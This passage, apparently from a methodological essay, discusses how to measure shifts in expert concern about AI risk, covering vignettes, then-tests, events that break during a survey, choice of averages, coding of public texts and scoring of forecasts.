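This gives (6 − 2) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.67 in the first wave and (4 − 0) ÷ (6 − 0) = 0.67 in the second. The respondent is as worried as before but now reserves high numbers for more extreme cases.

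The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the imaginary people, and that they all understand each description in the same way. Researchers who later tested health vignettes considered the second assumption highly questionable. It is even less certain for answers given at different times. In June 2026, thinking about AI risk every week might have seemed unusual even among AI researchers, but by October it might have seemed ordinary. Descriptions of sleep, money and career decisions would therefore work better than descriptions of attention to the news.

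King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, which takes time. With a statistical version of the method, researchers can give the vignettes to a random part of the sample or include them in only some waves. King and colleagues recommend asking for the self-rating first so that the vignettes don't influence it.

### Re-rating the past

Health researchers also look for this kind of response shift. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz published an influential model of it in 1999, partly to explain why seriously ill people often rate their quality of life about as highly as healthy people do. In their model, a change in health leads people to adapt, for instance by comparing themselves with different people or choosing new goals, and this changes what a good life means to them. Similarly, an AI researcher who joins a safety organisation may start comparing herself with more worried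 colleagues. She might then call herself "moderately worried" when she would once have said "very worried".

In a "then-test", people rate their past state again by their present standard. Suppose someone rated their worry at 6 in both spring and autumn, but in autumn also says that their spring worry was really a 4. By the logic of the then-test, their worry rose by two points, but the original ratings didn't show it because they used the scale more strictly in autumn.

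In 1979, George Howard and colleagues described people who rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to make them less dogmatic, apparently because the course had shown them how dogmatic they had been all along.

However, the respondent who now says 4 may misremember the spring. After a summer of alarming news, people may assume they were calmer before it, much like the students on the useless study skills course. The then-test can't distinguish a new standard from a false memory. Its result is more convincing if the vignettes show the same shift, so researchers could give both to a random half of the panel, with the then-test last.

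### Reasons and events named in advance

It is worth asking people why their answer changed immediately after they give the new one, even though people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. The options should include mundane reasons, such as having misread the question last time. Researchers can also ask beforehand which events would change a person's answer, then check whether those events occur, as in the 2023 debate project.

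A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute is a good model for such questions, though it couldn't measure change because it had only one round. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI systems had achieved certain results in tests of their research ability.

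| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumed result reduced the gap between the medians from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose. If AI succeeds at month-long projects, superforecasters should expect faster progress in a later survey, while experts' views should hardly change. The researchers would learn little from a high score on a set of day-long tasks, because many participants already expected one.

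The pilot also found a disagreement that such evidence would not settle. The median superforecaster gave each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than an 18% chance. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap.

Participants understood the condition differently, even though the organisers had defined it carefully. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but superforecasters were divided. A larger survey should therefore ask people what they think the condition implies before asking for their forecast.

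The events also have to be specific enough that everyone can agree whether they have happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests similar triggers for governments. For instance, if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off. A survey could use the same trigger. If an expert had said that this event would double their estimate of the risk, but their estimate stays the same after it happens, the researchers can ask whether other news reassured the expert, or whether they had misjudged their own reaction.

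### An event during the survey

When important news breaks during a survey, as it did in the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, researchers can compare answers given before and after it. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) explains when this comparison can show what effect the news had.

The attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015 happened while interviewers were conducting a large European survey. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the French government 0.88 points higher on a 0–10 scale than people interviewed before it. But they were also younger, better educated and harder to reach. To make the two groups more alike, researchers kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack and weighted the answers. The estimated effect was then 1.07 points, based on about 300 people instead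 of almost 1,900.

The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the timing of people's answers is unrelated to their views. This often fails because busy people answer later. Researchers can reduce the problem by inviting a random part of the panel each day and comparing people by invitation date instead of response date. They should also check whether the event changed who replied, since an alarming story could make worried people more willing to reply.

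The second assumption is that nothing else affected the answers at that time. OpenAI's findings about the break-in came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16, 2026, and the employees' open letter eight days after that. Comparing early July with early August would therefore measure the combined effect of the incident and the reactions to it. Researchers could isolate the effect of the first disclosure by using only answers from July 17 to 19, but they would have few respondents. With ten answers a day and a standard deviation of 2, comparing three days on each side of the disclosure gives a margin of error of about one point, while comparing 20 days reduces it to 0.4.

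Some company employees may have heard about the break-in before the public did, which would also weaken the comparison, so researchers should analyse their answers separately. Researchers should also check for a trend before the event, because concern that was already rising in June would have been higher in August even without an incident. Of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, only 11 checked for such a trend, and eight analysed non-response.

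One event may also be a poor guide to others. Frese (2025), in *The case for multiple UESDs and an application to migrant deaths*, re-examined a finding, based on fewer than 250 people, that Italians became much more favourable to immigration after a 2013 shipwreck that killed many migrants. Frese also analysed 15 later shipwrecks, using more than 100,000 responses in total. Only one had a statistically significant effect on attitudes to immigration in the main analysis, and that effect was less than a quarter the size of the original. A survey that ran throughout 2026 could have compared several AI incidents in the same way.

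### Which average to publish

Different averages can give different answers about whether concern rose. Suppose that five people give these probabilities of a catastrophe:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% |
| Mean | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Average of log-odds, converted back to a probability | 2.2% | 4.6% |

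The mean fell because one pessimist lowered their estimate by 20 percentage points. No one's revision changed the median. The third measure, which uses log-odds (the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p)), rose because two sceptics had multiplied their estimates by ten.

Log-odds suit small probabilities because a rise from 0.1% to 1% reflects much stronger evidence than a rise from 50% to 50.9%, although both are rises of 0.9 percentage points. In the METR pilot, both groups changed their estimates of extreme events by similar proportions when they assumed faster progress, but the superforecasters' estimates were so low that they hardly moved in percentage points. For someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, though, the ordinary mean may be more useful, because a fall from 50% to 30% removes much more expected harm than a rise from 0.1% to 1% adds.

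Log-odds are also undefined for an answer of 0%, so researchers have to replace it with a small number, and their choice affects the result. In a group of five, replacing a single zero with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% divides the average odds by about four.

The best solution is to publish every answer without names, with a code that links each person's answers across waves. Readers can then calculate any average, check whether heaping (answers clustering at round numbers) moved the median, and separate net change in the group from gross change in individual answers. If job and country could identify an expert, the researchers can leave those details out or publish them only for large groups.

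### Behaviour and public texts

Researchers can also track what experts do. Leaving a well-paid job means giving up income, so it may be better evidence of sincere concern than choosing 8 on a scale. To measure change, researchers should draw up a fixed list of people in advance and record their job moves, signatures and donations at regular intervals. If they counted only the resignations reported in newspapers, the count would also depend on how interested newspapers were in the subject.

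Behaviour has many causes besides worry. A researcher may move to a safety team because it is hiring, while an equally worried colleague may stay in their current job because they have a mortgage. Donations can rise because AI employees have become richer. Whether someone signs an open letter depends partly on what it demands and who has already signed. Behaviour is also better at revealing alarm than reassurance, because calm people rarely do anything to show it.

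Public texts are useful because they go back years. Researchers could collect everything that a fixed group of experts has published about AI risk, remove the dates, and have two people independently rate how worried each text sounds. Without the dates, raters are less likely to see a rise just because they expect one, although mentions of GPT-4 or the Hugging Face break-in may reveal when a text was written.

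Researchers should correct the raters' agreement for chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of the texts, and each classes 80% of all texts as worried. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, so the agreement is much weaker than 80% suggests. A language model could rate far more texts, but researchers should use the same version for every year, since a new version might apply the scale differently.

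Even perfect coding would measure only what people chose to publish. Noah Smith might not have written about AI in the week of his gloomy post if his rabbit had been well. An employee who is worried about AI but afraid of being sued may publish nothing about it. An anonymous survey of the same people would help show whether their opinions changed or only their willingness to write about them.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

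The most serious objection to measuring concern through probabilities is that nobody can ever score the important ones. Humanity's survival until 2100 wouldn't show whether 1% or 20% was the better estimate of extinction risk, and nobody would be alive to score the estimates after an extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

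Researchers can score forecasts of nearer events, such as whether an AI will complete a certain task within a year. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. But people who forecast such events well may not forecast extinction well, and in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with long-run estimates of risk.

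Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. This gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that are unlikely to be answered soon. However, it also rewards them for guessing which views are fashionable, so it could make a change of fashion look like a change of belief.

A survey can measure whether experts have become more worried without determining whether the worry is justified. If researchers give more weight to experts who score well on short-run forecasts and update the weights after every survey wave, the average level of worry can rise even when nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore use the same weights for every wave they compare.
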